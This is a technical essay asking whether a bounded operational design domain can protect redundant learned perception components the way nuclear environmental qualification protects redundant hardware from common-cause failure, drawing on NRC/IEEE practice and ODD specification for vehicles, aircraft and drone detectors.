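# Operational Design Domains and Environmental Qualification: Can a Bounded Domain Protect Redundant Learned Components?

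## Redundant channels, shared causes and the question about domains

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which designers intend a system, or one of its components, to work. An automated vehicle's ODD might be freeways by day in good weather, in which case its maker would claim nothing about snow or city streets. Environmental qualification (EQ), an older practice best known from nuclear power plants, provides evidence that equipment will still perform its safety function under the heat, steam, radiation and other stresses of the accidents it must survive. Plants install safety equipment in duplicate or triplicate, but one accident can expose every copy to the same steam at once, so without that evidence the spare copies might add very little protection.

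Automated vehicles also have redundancy, since several components on one vehicle can each detect a pedestrian. Many of these components are neural networks, whose behaviour is learned from training data. Specifying an ODD and testing the networks inside it might protect them in the way that EQ protects redundant pumps, but that depends on how components come to fail together.

### Redundancy and the common cause

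Redundancy means giving a system more than one way, or channel, to perform the same safety function. A demand is one occasion on which the channels must respond correctly. If a system has two channels and either alone is enough to keep people safe, the dangerous outcome is joint failure, in which both channels fail on the same demand. When each channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the failures are independent, meaning that one channel's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails, the probability of joint failure is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

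The same arithmetic reduces the amount of testing needed, which explains much of its appeal. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) set out the calculation for automated driving in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. With the numbers above, a tester who wants 95% confidence that the whole system fails less than once in a million demands needs about three million demands without a failure. The tester could instead show that each channel fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which by their formula takes about 3,700 failure-free demands per channel, but this is enough only if the two channels are independent.

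Redundant channels are not independent when one cause can make both fail. For example, a flood can disable two pumps on the same floor, or a technician can calibrate two sensors with the same faulty gauge. A common-cause failure is a joint failure with a shared cause, rather than two unrelated failures that coincide.

The usual way to put a number on it is the beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that strike all channels at once. Let beta be 5% for the two channels above. Each fails on one demand in 1,000, and 5% of that is 50 in a million: this is how often the shared cause knocks out both. The other 95% of each channel's failures are independent, and two of those coincide with probability 0.00095 × 0.00095, about 0.9 in a million. Joint failure therefore has a probability of about 51 in a million, some fifty times the figure for independent channels, and nearly all of it comes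 from the shared cause. With *p* for the failure probability of one channel and *β* for the beta factor, the approximation is

$$P(\text{joint failure}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

The second term contains *p* squared and the first does not, so for reliable channels the first term is larger for almost any beta. At one failure in 1,000, a beta of 0.1% doubles the rate of joint failure compared with fully independent channels. Adding a third identical channel helps little, because it reduces the independent term to less than one in a billion but leaves the shared-cause term unchanged at 50 in a million.

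Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, concludes that redundancy can never push the probability of total failure below that of the common cause. He says common causes typically account for one tenth of all failures, which would give the two channels a joint failure rate of about 101 in a million. He recommends diverse technologies and manufacturers, physical separation and shielding, and no shared power, control or location, but adds that external events and shared vulnerabilities may still defeat these measures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protection at the Large Hadron Collider, similarly advises using different physical quantities or signal paths to make two channels less exposed to a common cause.

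### Learned components that fail with nothing broken

Pairing a camera with a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) seems like a good application of that advice. Suppose an automated vehicle has two pedestrian detectors, one neural network that uses camera images and another that uses the lidar's distance measurements, and either can make the vehicle brake. Real vehicles often merge the two data streams in a single fusion network, but separate channels make the intended benefit of redundancy easier to see.

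Both networks are learned components. Engineers write down what a conventional part must do, but the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar measurement. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the network makes few errors on the examples. It rarely eliminates those errors, and even if it did, the network could still fail on new inputs. The National Academies note that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Validation methods for critical subsystems aim at failure rates below one in a billion, and the committee considers that gap essentially impossible to close by statistical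 learning alone. One failure in 1,000 is therefore a generous figure for a learned channel, which gives designers a reason to add a second.

A network can miss a pedestrian without a cracked lens, a loose cable or a bug, because it may be computing exactly what its parameters specify. Car makers have separate standards for malfunctions and for failures of this kind. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 extends the work to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret a situation. Under ISO 21448, engineers search for insufficiencies in the design and for the triggering conditions that expose them, such as, perhaps, low sun behind a pedestrian. If a single triggering condition exposes insufficiencies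 in both the camera and lidar networks, the vehicle suffers a common-cause failure even though no part has malfunctioned.

The most obvious way for this to happen is through shared training data. If engineers train both networks on the same recorded drives, and those drives contain few wheelchair users, both networks learn little about wheelchair users. Buying the networks from two suppliers may not help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write and test software, points out that two vendors' models still share a dependency when their training data overlap. The point applies fairly readily to perception networks, though the paper offers no measurements for them.

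Shared inputs are another route, and here there can be a fault that isn't visible in either sensor. Designers of fusion algorithms often assume that sensors degrade independently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a case where this assumption holds, in which direct sunlight blinds a camera while a radar keeps its range measurements. It also covers cases where the assumption fails. Software upstream of the fusion step can freeze or delay frames, and a calibration fault can shift the sensors' coordinates relative to one another while each sensor appears healthy when inspected alone.

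Some cases are also inherently hard. A child mostly hidden behind a parked van gives the camera few pixels and the lidar few reflections, and using a different supplier or training set does not change that.

Measurements suggest that camera and lidar detectors miss the same pedestrians more often than independent detectors would. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector over nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and noted which detector found each labelled object. The camera network missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar network 50.8%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 29.4% of pedestrians, but both missed 37.1%, about a quarter more. The individual miss rates are high mainly because the labels include people who are far away or largely hidden, so they are not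 the miss rate of any vehicle on the road. Some of the excess over independence presumably comes from pedestrians who would be hard for any sensor to detect.

Varying the training reduces correlated errors less than one might hope. In their 2021 experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers on small academic data sets and made them progressively more different in training data, architecture and starting parameters. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60, where independence would give zero. If a correlation of that size held between two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, both would fail together about 600 times in a million, so the second channel would remove only four failures in ten. The experiments, which the team described as preliminary, do not establish that the correlation would hold at such low failure rates. A special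 training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Feeding the networks different two-dimensional projections of three-dimensional digits, a toy version of using different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but still not enough to justify the reduction in test data.

### The analogy, stated as a claim

In nuclear plants, EQ removes one large source of common-cause failure, the harsh environment of an accident. The analogous claim for the vehicle would be that the environment will not disable all the channels together inside the verified ODD. "Environment" here has to include light, weather, road layout and other road users, since all of these can make a detector fail, and "disable" has to include a healthy network giving a wrong answer. This claim combines two engineering literatures, and none of the writers cited here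 from either one advocates it.

A bounded domain can offer some protection. Dense fog hides pedestrians from a camera and also scatters a lidar's laser pulses, so it can make both detectors fail at once. A maker who excludes dense fog from the ODD, and whose vehicle reliably stays out of it, removes this common cause of failure without any special training of the networks.

But the claim needs separate evidence that each channel works in the domain and that the channels do not fail together there. Suppose a tester puts the vehicle through a million demands inside its ODD, and the camera network and the lidar network each fail on 1,000 of them. Each meets a target of one failure in 1,000 demands. If both networks failed on the same 1,000 demands, the second channel added nothing and the system also failed once in 1,000. If the two sets of failures do not overlap, the system never failed. If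 the failures were independent, about one demand would be in both sets. The two failure rates are the same in all three cases, so the tester needs a record of which demands each network failed on to distinguish them. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* makes the same distinction between a physical barrier's effectiveness and its independence, and explains that a highly reliable barrier may add less protection than expected if it shares a dominant common cause with the next layer.

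For hardware, the distinction often matters little. If qualified pumps withstand steam, then steam causes no failures in them, joint or otherwise, though they may still fail for other reasons. Evidence about a learned component is weaker. It is a failure rate within the domain, and those failures happen under conditions that the other channel shares. Showing that a network performs well in rain leaves open whether the few rainy scenes it gets wrong are also the ones the other network gets wrong.

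### Two objections

One objection is that a claim that holds "inside the ODD" is useful only if someone can tell what is inside. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle that may drive itself only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the vehicle is on a freeway, but the vehicle needs computer vision to measure the light and check for fog or rain, and a check that depends on a learned component can itself make errors. Such a runtime check, called an ODD monitor, can also share a cause of failure with the channels it protects. If the fog check uses the same camera as the pedestrian detector, whatever degrades that camera may degrade both. Training data does not give a clear boundary either. Images and lidar point clouds have so many dimensions that every input lies far from every other, so, as the National Academies explain, it is hard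 even to define which inputs the data covers.

The other objection applies even if the ODD's boundary is perfectly sharp. Conditions can change within the stated ODD, which is called an in-domain shift, because new inputs appear or familiar ones become more or less common. Learning algorithms tend to accept more errors on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones, and the National Academies warn that error rates rise when the rare cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system that its developers train at a university hospital and then deploy at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. For the vehicle, the equivalent might be a freeway after a stadium event, when people walk along the hard shoulder in daylight and fine weather, and every condition in the ODD still holds. If both networks learned from drives in which almost nobody walks on a freeway, both may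 start to miss people on the same afternoon, and a monitor that checks only road type, light and weather would not intervene.

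## How environmental qualification protects redundant hardware

When a pipe carrying reactor cooling water breaks inside a nuclear plant, the accident creates a need for safety equipment and can also damage it. The escaping water flashes into steam and fills the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Cooling the reactor then depends on valves, motors and instruments, some of which are in the steam. Technicians could test this equipment every month for years in the plant's ordinary air without learning whether any of it would survive the steam.

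The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, requires EQ for this reason. NRC staff follow the Standard Review Plan when they assess licence applications. Section 3.11 of the plan, *Environmental Qualification of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment* (2007), gives the purpose of EQ as "to avoid common-cause failure" when design basis events create harsh environments. Design basis events are the conditions that engineers must design a plant to withstand, from normal operation to major accidents and natural disasters. The current international standard, IEC/IEEE (2016), published jointly by the International Electrotechnical Commission and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, has the same aim.

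### Why steam can defeat channels of different design

Jones recommends diversity as a defense against common causes, but it gives limited protection against a harsh environment. Two pressure transmitters from different makers have different circuits, but each needs insulation around its wires, a seal that keeps moisture out and terminals that don't leak current. Hot steam under pressure degrades all three. Motors might also produce less torque at high temperature, the NRC notes, which could leave a pump or valve without enough force to move. One pipe break can therefore disable a valve and a transmitter from different makers through different mechanisms.

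Suppose again that two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000 when tested in ordinary air. If steam from a pipe break disables both channels on one demand in 100, they fail together on about one demand in 100, roughly ten thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

In *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, Blanchard and Youngblood call a harsh environment a common-mode challenge "even across different component types" and estimate how much of one plant's safety depends on equipment that can withstand it. They began with the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which models how combinations of failures lead to reactor core damage. Of the several thousand components in the model, over 200 are inside the containment. They excluded tanks, manual valves and other items that steam would not disable, and sorted the rest into about 50 groups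 of identical components with the same function. They assumed that if steam disabled one member of a group, it would disable them all. Then they assumed that every group fails in every type of accident that exposes it to a harsh environment, and looked for the groups whose protection would bring the risk back down.

A conventional ranking by contribution to risk selected 13 groups. When only those were protected in the model, the estimated frequency of core damage was several times the original figure. A different method, which required at least two unlikely failures between any initiating fault and core damage, selected 17 groups. Protecting those brought the estimate to within 10% of the original.

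Two of the important items in that selection are sets of level transmitters on the steam generators, the heat exchangers that carry heat away from the reactor's cooling water. One set starts a backup water supply automatically. The other belongs to a separate control system, and operators would read it to start the supply by hand if the automatic start failed. An automatic circuit and a human operator are very different channels, but both depend on transmitters that one accident can fill with steam. The study assumes that unqualified equipment always fails in a harsh environment and that qualified equipment never fails because of it, so it provides no evidence about how well EQ works. On those assumptions, most of the plant's redundancy against such accidents exists only if about a third of the exposed groups have been qualified.

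### From an equipment list to an accident profile

The binding requirements are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 50.49), which dates from January 1983. They were still in force in July 2026, when the NRC proposed a package of 17 changes that would affect the same part of its regulations, according to Power Magazine.

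A plant operator must first list the electrical equipment that shuts the reactor down, keeps it shut down, preserves the boundary around its cooling water or limits a release of radioactivity, along with certain instruments for monitoring the plant after an accident. The list must also cover ordinary equipment whose failure could stop a safety item from working, which might include a heater whose short circuit would cut off a shared power supply. For each item, the operator records the performance it must deliver, the voltage, frequency and load at which it can do so, and the environmental conditions where it is installed.

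Those conditions come from the most severe accident during or after which the item has to work. The operator determines how temperature and pressure at that location change over time, and accounts for humidity and, where water could cover the item, submergence. Many plants spray chemicals into the containment to cool it and capture radioactive material. If a single failure in the spray system could change the mixture, the operator must assume the most severe mixture that could result. The operator also adds the radiation dose from the accident to the dose over the item's whole installed life.

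IEEE (1974), the version of the standard that underlies much later practice, gives typical conditions for a pressurised water reactor. Within ten seconds of the break, the temperature rises from 120°F to 300°F (149°C) and the pressure reaches 70 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric. Both stay there for ten hours. They then drop to 210°F and 40 psi until the fourth day, and to 167°F and 5 psi for the rest of the year. An alkaline spray containing boric acid falls continuously on the equipment for the first 24 hours. The radiation dose reaches 150 million rads (1.5 million grays) after a year.

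For comparison, the most sensitive organic materials begin to show damage at some dose above 10,000 rads, according to the NRC's *Environmental Qualification of Certain Electric Equipment Important to Safety* (1984), the first revision of its Regulatory Guide 1.89. The NRC declined to accept IEEE's typical profile in place of plant-specific calculations unless the operator could show by analysis that the profile applied to its plant. For a major loss of cooling water, the NRC told operators to assume that all of the reactor's noble gases, half of its halogens (which include iodine) and 1% of its other fission products would escape into the containment at once.

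### Margins

The accident profile is a calculation, so the tester adds margins that make the test more severe. Under 10 CFR 50.49, these margins must cover unquantified uncertainty, such as small differences between production units and errors in the test instruments. They are normally added to any conservatism already in the profile. IEEE suggested the following margins in 1974.

| Test condition | Suggested margin |
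|---|---|
| Temperature | +15°F (8°C) |
| Pressure | +10% of gauge pressure, but no more than 10 psi |
| Radiation | +10% of the accident dose |
| Supply voltage | ±10% of the rated value |
| Supply frequency | ±5% |
| Operating time after the event | +10% |
| Initial surge and peak temperature | Apply at least twice |
| Vibration | +10% of acceleration |

For the typical pressurised water reactor, the margins raise the peak to 315°F and 77 psi and the accident dose to 165 million rads. But the tester can't always apply the full temperature margin. In saturated steam (steam in equilibrium with liquid water), temperature determines pressure, so raising one raises the other. IEEE therefore limits the temperature margin so that the pressure exceeds the saturation pressure at the peak service temperature by no more than 10 psi. At 300°F, the full 15 degrees would raise the pressure by about 16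 psi, according to steam tables, so the tester can add only about nine degrees.

The NRC accepted these values in 1984, except for the 10% margin on time, which would add only six seconds to a one-minute task. For equipment needed only in the first ten hours of an accident, the NRC instead wanted the item to keep working for at least one hour longer than the accident analysis assumed, unless the operator could justify less. In a supplement to *Bulletin 79-01B* (1980), the NRC's staff had considered time the most significant margin, because only one unit was tested and that test had to cover both small and large pipe breaks.

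IEEE (2004) later stopped recommending the second surge, reasoning that increases in temperature, pressure, radiation and operating time already give a measurable margin. The 2016 international standard then merged IEEE's text with the IEC's. White and Konnik (2017), who led the IEEE working group, report that the merged standard gathers the margins into a single table. An NRC notice (2023) announced the second revision of Regulatory Guide 1.89, which endorses the 2016 standard with clarifications, exceptions and supplements. The guide describes one acceptable way of meeting the rule, and operators may use others.

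### One test for many units

The regulation lets an operator qualify equipment in four ways: by testing an identical item under identical conditions, or under similar conditions with an analysis that justifies the difference; by testing a similar item and supplying an analysis; by relying on experience with identical or similar equipment under similar conditions; or by combining analysis with partial test data. Experience alone seldom helps qualify equipment for accidents, because few plants have had one. White and Konnik note that the 2016 standard allows experience as the sole evidence only for mild environments. Relying on analysis alone is also difficult. IEEE's committee wrote in 1974 that there were generally no mathematical models that could predict all the performance characteristics of electrical equipment at once, over time and across environments. Engineers mainly used analysis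 to vary one stress while holding the others constant.

IEEE therefore preferred the type test, in which engineers test one or more sample units and apply the result to the whole design. They inspect the sample for handling damage, but may not use the inspection to pick out a good one. They run it under normal conditions to obtain a baseline, then at the extremes of its electrical ratings. Next they age it artificially to the condition expected at the end of its qualified life, which is the period the test result covers, and subject it to vibration, including a simulated earthquake. After this they expose it to steam, and it must operate through the simulated accident and the period that follows. Finally, they take it apart and record the state of its insulation, bearings and contacts.

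The order of the tests matters because aged insulation that would withstand steam alone might fail if it is shaken first, and IEEE requires the tester to justify the chosen sequence as the most severe for that item. In 1984 the NRC added that testers should monitor continuously for momentary failures, such as a relay contact opening briefly, because checks before and after the test would miss them.

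Testing one unit gives very little statistical evidence of a design's reliability. A design with a 95% chance of failing in the accident would still pass a single test one time in 20, so one pass shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below 95%. A tester would have to put about 3,000 units through the accident without a failure to show by sampling alone, with the same confidence, that fewer than one unit in 1,000 would fail.

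Engineers accept far fewer because they rely on a physical argument. Every unit of the design contains the same materials in the same arrangement, those materials fail when stress exceeds what they can bear, and the test applied more stress than the plant expects. If the argument holds, steam should disable none of the installed units, so the tester does not need to measure how often the channels fail together.

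### Evidence for plants already running

The NRC licensed many reactors before it required this evidence in full. It issued a circular on the subject in May 1978 and a series of bulletins up to October 1980 (NRC, 2019). Operators had to find every electrical item their emergency procedures relied on, work out whether an accident could expose it to harsh conditions, and look for proof that it would work.

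At regional meetings in July 1980, operators asked the NRC what to do about tests under IEEE's 1971 standard that had left out ageing. The NRC answered that they must justify the omission if the test was complete and add ageing if it had not begun. Missing evidence could itself be a reportable problem. NRC staff counted inadequate or missing data among the factors in deciding whether an operator still had reasonable assurance that a component would work.

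The NRC's deadlines suggest how much work qualification took. In September 1980 the NRC wanted all exposed safety-related electrical equipment in operating plants qualified by the end of June 1982. The 1983 rule extended the deadline to March 1985 at the latest, and allowed extensions to November 1985 for particular items and possibly longer in exceptional cases. Operators did not have to requalify equipment that the NRC had already required them to qualify under the earlier guidelines, so the strictness of the evidence may vary with a reactor's age.

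### What EQ leaves to other measures

The regulation excludes equipment in a mild environment, meaning one that never becomes significantly more severe than it is during normal plant operation. For a control room cabinet, plant operators generally satisfy the NRC by writing the expected conditions into the design and the purchase specification. Years of ordinary service in effect test the cabinet, and most weaknesses should show up one at a time. This reasoning depends on the room staying mild. A ventilation failure could affect every channel in the room, and NRC staff separately review the ventilation that maintains a controlled environment in rooms with safety equipment.

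Earthquakes, external floods and other natural events also fall under separate requirements, although IEEE's type test includes simulated seismic shaking. The original scheme did not cover accidents worse than the plant's design basis, and the 2016 standard covers only some of them.

For learned components, the most important thing EQ leaves out is design errors. If engineers give all the channels the same wrong trip setting, every channel can work properly in steam and still trip at the wrong point. White and Konnik report that the 2016 standard does not cover the design and modification of digital systems. It does require testers to run any software during the test and to describe their test cases in enough detail to show adequate coverage of functions such as response time and accuracy, which might expose some faults. But by the NRC's definition, EQ only verifies that equipment performs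 its function under environmental stress. An equivalent test of a vehicle's computer could confirm that it calculates correctly when hot, wet and shaking, but the network running on it could still miss pedestrians.

### Four conditions behind the argument

The physical argument holds only if engineers can list and measure the stresses that matter, the tested sample represents the installed units, the test team can reproduce the end-of-life condition beforehand, and the stresses can be ranked by severity, so that the worst case covers milder ones. These conditions are inferred from the requirements above; neither the NRC nor IEEE publishes them as a list.

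For most hardware, the list of stresses is short, and ordinary instruments can measure nearly all of them. The list has still needed correction. It included water from the start, but the NRC describes how moisture can collect in electrical enclosures that are above the flood level and have no drain holes, until the components inside are under water. An operator who considered only flood levels would have listed those components as never submerged. The remedy is to drill drain holes or qualify the components for submergence.

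Electromagnetic interference was a different sort of gap. IEEE explained in its 2003 revision that older instruments had worked well enough despite the interference in nuclear plants for qualification to ignore it, but that digital and advanced analogue replacements may be more vulnerable. Interference can therefore become a stress worth testing even if the plant's environment stays the same, so engineers have to consider the technology as well as the environment when they list the stresses to test, and revisit the list whenever the technology changes.

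The tested sample represents the installed units only if the manufacturer keeps making the same product. IEEE asks for a review of any change in materials, lubricant, clearances or manufacturing process, and for a new qualification if the change could affect the safety function. White and Konnik mention that the 2016 standard adds the software version of programmable parts to the records. Operators must also qualify replacement equipment unless they have sound reasons not to. This uniformity makes a single test useful, but it also means that identical channels share every flaw the test fails to trigger.

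Reproducing the condition of equipment at the end of its life is harder. The NRC conceded in 1984 that the best available methods could not simulate every significant kind of degradation, and cited oxygen diffusion, humidity and accumulated deposits as examples of uncertain processes. It suggested combining artificial ageing with surveillance and maintenance of selected installed equipment, aimed at the kinds of degradation that laboratories could not reproduce.

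Testers save the most work when they can rank conditions by severity. A transmitter that survives 315°F doesn't need separate tests at the lower temperatures that smaller breaks might produce. If one accident is hotter and another lasts longer, testers can use a single profile that lies above both temperature curves, as IEEE did when it combined the conditions for two types of reactor. IEEE tells testers to use a negative margin wherever a lower value makes the test more severe, as a low supply voltage might for a motor.

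Even for hardware, combined stresses make it harder to rank conditions by severity. The NRC noted in 1984 that hot, dry superheated steam followed by saturated steam may be the limiting condition, so the accident with the highest peak temperature isn't necessarily the worst. NRC-published research on digital instruments found that high temperature combined with high humidity was potentially significant for risk. Passing a hot test and then a humid test doesn't show that a component can withstand both conditions at once. Type tests raised the same doubt. An accident exposes equipment to steam and radiation together, but laboratories often applied them one after the other, and in 1984 researchers were still investigating whether that was valid. The regulation requires operators to consider such synergistic effects when they are "believed to have a significant effect", which leaves out any combination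 that nobody yet suspects.

A radiation dose delivered quickly can damage a cable less than the same dose delivered slowly. If a cable will absorb 50 million rads over 40 years, a laboratory that delivers the same dose in 50 hours uses a dose rate about 7,000 times higher. Radiation harms many plastics partly by helping oxygen attack them, and oxygen takes time to seep into a cable. At the laboratory's dose rate, the reaction uses up oxygen faster than more can arrive, so the interior escapes some of the damage that decades of slow exposure would cause.

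The usual remedy is a larger total dose. IEEE recommended this in 1974, and White and Konnik report that the 2016 standard keeps the advice. Heat has a similar limit. Above a certain temperature, a material changes in ways it never would during slow ageing, and the 2016 standard forbids testers to exceed that temperature. IEEE's general rule for extrapolating from accelerated tests is that if equipment fails differently in the test than expected in service, engineers must reduce the test's intensity until the failures match.

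## How an operational design domain is specified and tested

For a learned component, the nearest equivalent of EQ's accident profile is the ODD. In a paper for a 2026 meeting, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This would be a fair description of EQ if "accident environment" replaced "operational domain". But AI assurance and EQ differ considerably in how they produce the evidence and in what the written conditions have to describe.

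### Definitions for cars and for aircraft

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. The usual definition is in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, known as J3016 and last revised in April 2021. SAE defines an ODD as the operating conditions that a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed for. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* quotes the definition as including, but not limited to, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. ISO has marked its international counterpart to J3016, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

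SAE's definition doesn't fix a format for an ODD. ISO 34503 (2023) supplies concepts and requirements for writing one down. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) uses the standard's vocabulary for a drone detector. It divides the world into environmental conditions such as season and cloud, scenery such as buildings, and dynamic elements such as drones and birds. Each element has attributes, such as the position of the sun or the type of drone, and the ODD restricts the values those attributes can take.

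Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA's "operational domain" covers the whole system and is roughly what the car industry means by an ODD. EASA reserves "ODD" for the AI/ML constituent, the part of the system that contains the trained models and the software that prepares their inputs and handles their outputs. This ODD must be more detailed than the system's domain and must also provide "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". Developers must define its parameters and trace each one to the corresponding system parameter, if there is one, but EASA does not prescribe a method.

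Those requirements come from EASA's concept paper on AI, whose Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA has put a Proposed Issue 03 out for consultation, which adds systems with more autonomy and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025.

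### Allocating a domain to a learned component

Aerospace engineers write requirements for a whole aircraft and then allocate them to its subsystems, adding detail at each level. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, do the same with operating conditions. The aircraft has an operational domain, and each lower layer receives the part of that domain in which it must work.

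Their example starts from a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) at which an aircraft may fly. A constituent that works only during takeoff is assigned the low-speed, low-altitude part of the envelope, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The designers have too little takeoff data from below sea level to train a model there, so they limit the model to sea level and above. The constituent must still cover the altitudes below, so its other software must recognise inputs from there and send them to an alternative function instead of the model.

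The difference between a vehicle's ODD and the ODDs of its components matters for redundancy, although Kaakai and colleagues mainly consider single models and leave combinations of constituents to future work. A vehicle's ODD might run from dawn until midnight while the camera network's ODD stops at dusk. After dusk, only the lidar network is working inside its own ODD. The vehicle then has one channel supported by evidence instead of two, which a designer who reads only the vehicle's ODD would not notice.

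Kaakai and colleagues group a domain's parameters into three kinds. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature or the brightness of an image, describe the aircraft's surroundings. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch, describe the aircraft's own state. System health parameters specify whether the component must work only when the rest of the system does, or also with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. For each parameter, engineers give a range and, where relevant, how often its values occur.

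Specifying weather and place is not enough, because a network's inputs are numbers produced by sensors and software, and an error in producing them can make conditions outside the domain look normal. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of an aircraft at 20,000 feet, which is outside the takeoff domain, but a scaling error turns the altitude into 2,000 feet. The model then responds to the wrong altitude, and a check on the range of its inputs would not detect the error. They call such data inliers and suggest comparing independent, dissimilar inputs to catch them.

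A parameter missing from the ODD is harder to deal with. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. If the ODD lists only altitude and Mach number, and the training data came from cooler conditions, the model can receive a familiar pair of numbers when the learned response is wrong. Kaakai and colleagues call this novelty and warn that a runtime check may be unable to detect it, because if the designers had known which feature to check, they would already have put it in the ODD. EQ's list of stresses needed correction too, but the list of conditions for a learned component is longer and much less certain.

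### From drones over a city to pixels

The drone detector of Belcaid and colleagues, which protects a sensitive site, is a fully worked example of allocation. Its radar finds objects up to 5 km away but classifies small ones poorly, so a camera and a neural network confirm whether an object is a drone. The network must find objects at least half a metre across at distances of up to 800 metres.

Domain experts began with operational scenarios. One is set on a clear winter afternoon in Europe, with the sun in view. A 50 cm drone enters from the left at a distance of 450 metres and flies towards the system at one metre per second, with low buildings behind it. The team condensed the scenarios into constraints for the system: drones with two or four rotors, between 50 cm and 1 metre in size, over urban, suburban or rural ground, between 6 am and 10 pm, in sunny to slightly cloudy conditions.

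They also looked for awkward cases. A drone painted green to blend into grass is an edge case, which the designers must deliberately include in training and testing. Distant aeroplanes and helicopters, which can look like drones, count as outliers. The team proposes to make them rare by forbidding installation near airports, so whoever chooses the site must follow part of the ODD.

A network that receives images can't use "suburban" or "slightly cloudy" directly, so the team restated the constraints as image properties. The rows below pair their image parameters with the system conditions they roughly correspond to.

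| System condition | Parameter for the learned component |
|---|---|
| Drones of 0.5 to 1 m, at varying distances | Size of objects in the image, from 20 to 400 pixels, with 95% below 100 |
| Drones may enter or leave on any side | Position of objects spread uniformly over the image |
| Backgrounds from clear sky to grass | Main visual patterns have wavelengths above 20 pixels |
| Daylight hours and cloud | Mean brightness within a set range |

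The published size limits are in square pixels, but the team checks them by counting boxes smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 square pixels. The limits make sense as side lengths, which is how the table gives them. An inspector who read the limits as areas could reject data that the team accepted.

Checking the data against the position requirement revealed that 70% of the objects in the original images were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on these images might learn to associate drones with the middle of the picture and miss those at the edges, where intruders first appear. The team surrounded each image with background images and cropped a 640 by 640 pixel window at a random position that still contained the drone. They also built mosaics of four smaller images with slight changes in brightness and geometry, and varied the number of drones from zero to four. The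 final data set was more than three times the size of the original, with objects spread evenly both horizontally and vertically.

These steps made the data nominally match the ODD but added no flights. A thousand crops of one photograph still show the same drone under the same sky, and darkening a noon picture lowers its mean brightness without producing the long shadows or camera noise of a real evening. The team then divided the enlarged data set into training, validation and test sets. Unless all crops from one photograph stay in the same set, the test set could contain near-copies of training images, which would make the network's score too high.

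The radar normally points the camera towards the object, so most drones in service may well appear near the centre. The team still used a uniform spread because they did not consider the radar's aim reliable. This makes the camera network less dependent on the radar, but a test on evenly spread objects does not measure the miss rate in service.

### Checking that the data cover the domain

An engineer can check each range separately, as the team did for position and size, and still miss a combination. A simplified version of the drone ODD with two types of drone, three types of ground, two lighting conditions, four parts of the day and three distance zones has 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3, or 144, combinations. Adding ten yes-or-no conditions would bring the total to about 147,000.

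Software testers often reduce the number of tests with pairwise testing, which requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one test. Twelve well-chosen tests can cover every pair in the 144 combinations. This works well when an error depends on only one or two settings, but we can't assume that about a network's errors. A network might detect drones under any two of three conditions, such as a grass background, dusk and long range, and still fail when all three occur together.

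Kaakai and colleagues require a model to behave correctly at edge cases, where one parameter is at its limit, and at corner cases, where several are. Engineers must exclude corner cases that cannot occur, such as a takeoff at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways. Testing the extremes resembles EQ's worst-case test, but it gives less assurance about the conditions between them. A network may work on the brightest and darkest permitted images and fail on some in between.

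In his doctoral project, Rabe tries to make coverage checkable in both directions. He treats an ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's own motion, the motion of others and the environment, and excludes implausible ones, such as a crossing car on a highway. A mapping then links every scenario to the data points that show it, so that he can find both scenarios that lack data and images that don't belong in the domain. Rabe proposes three properties for the mapping: every scenario has some data, every scenario has enough data, and the distribution of data across scenarios represents the domain without bias. He had not yet evaluated the method on established collections of driving images.

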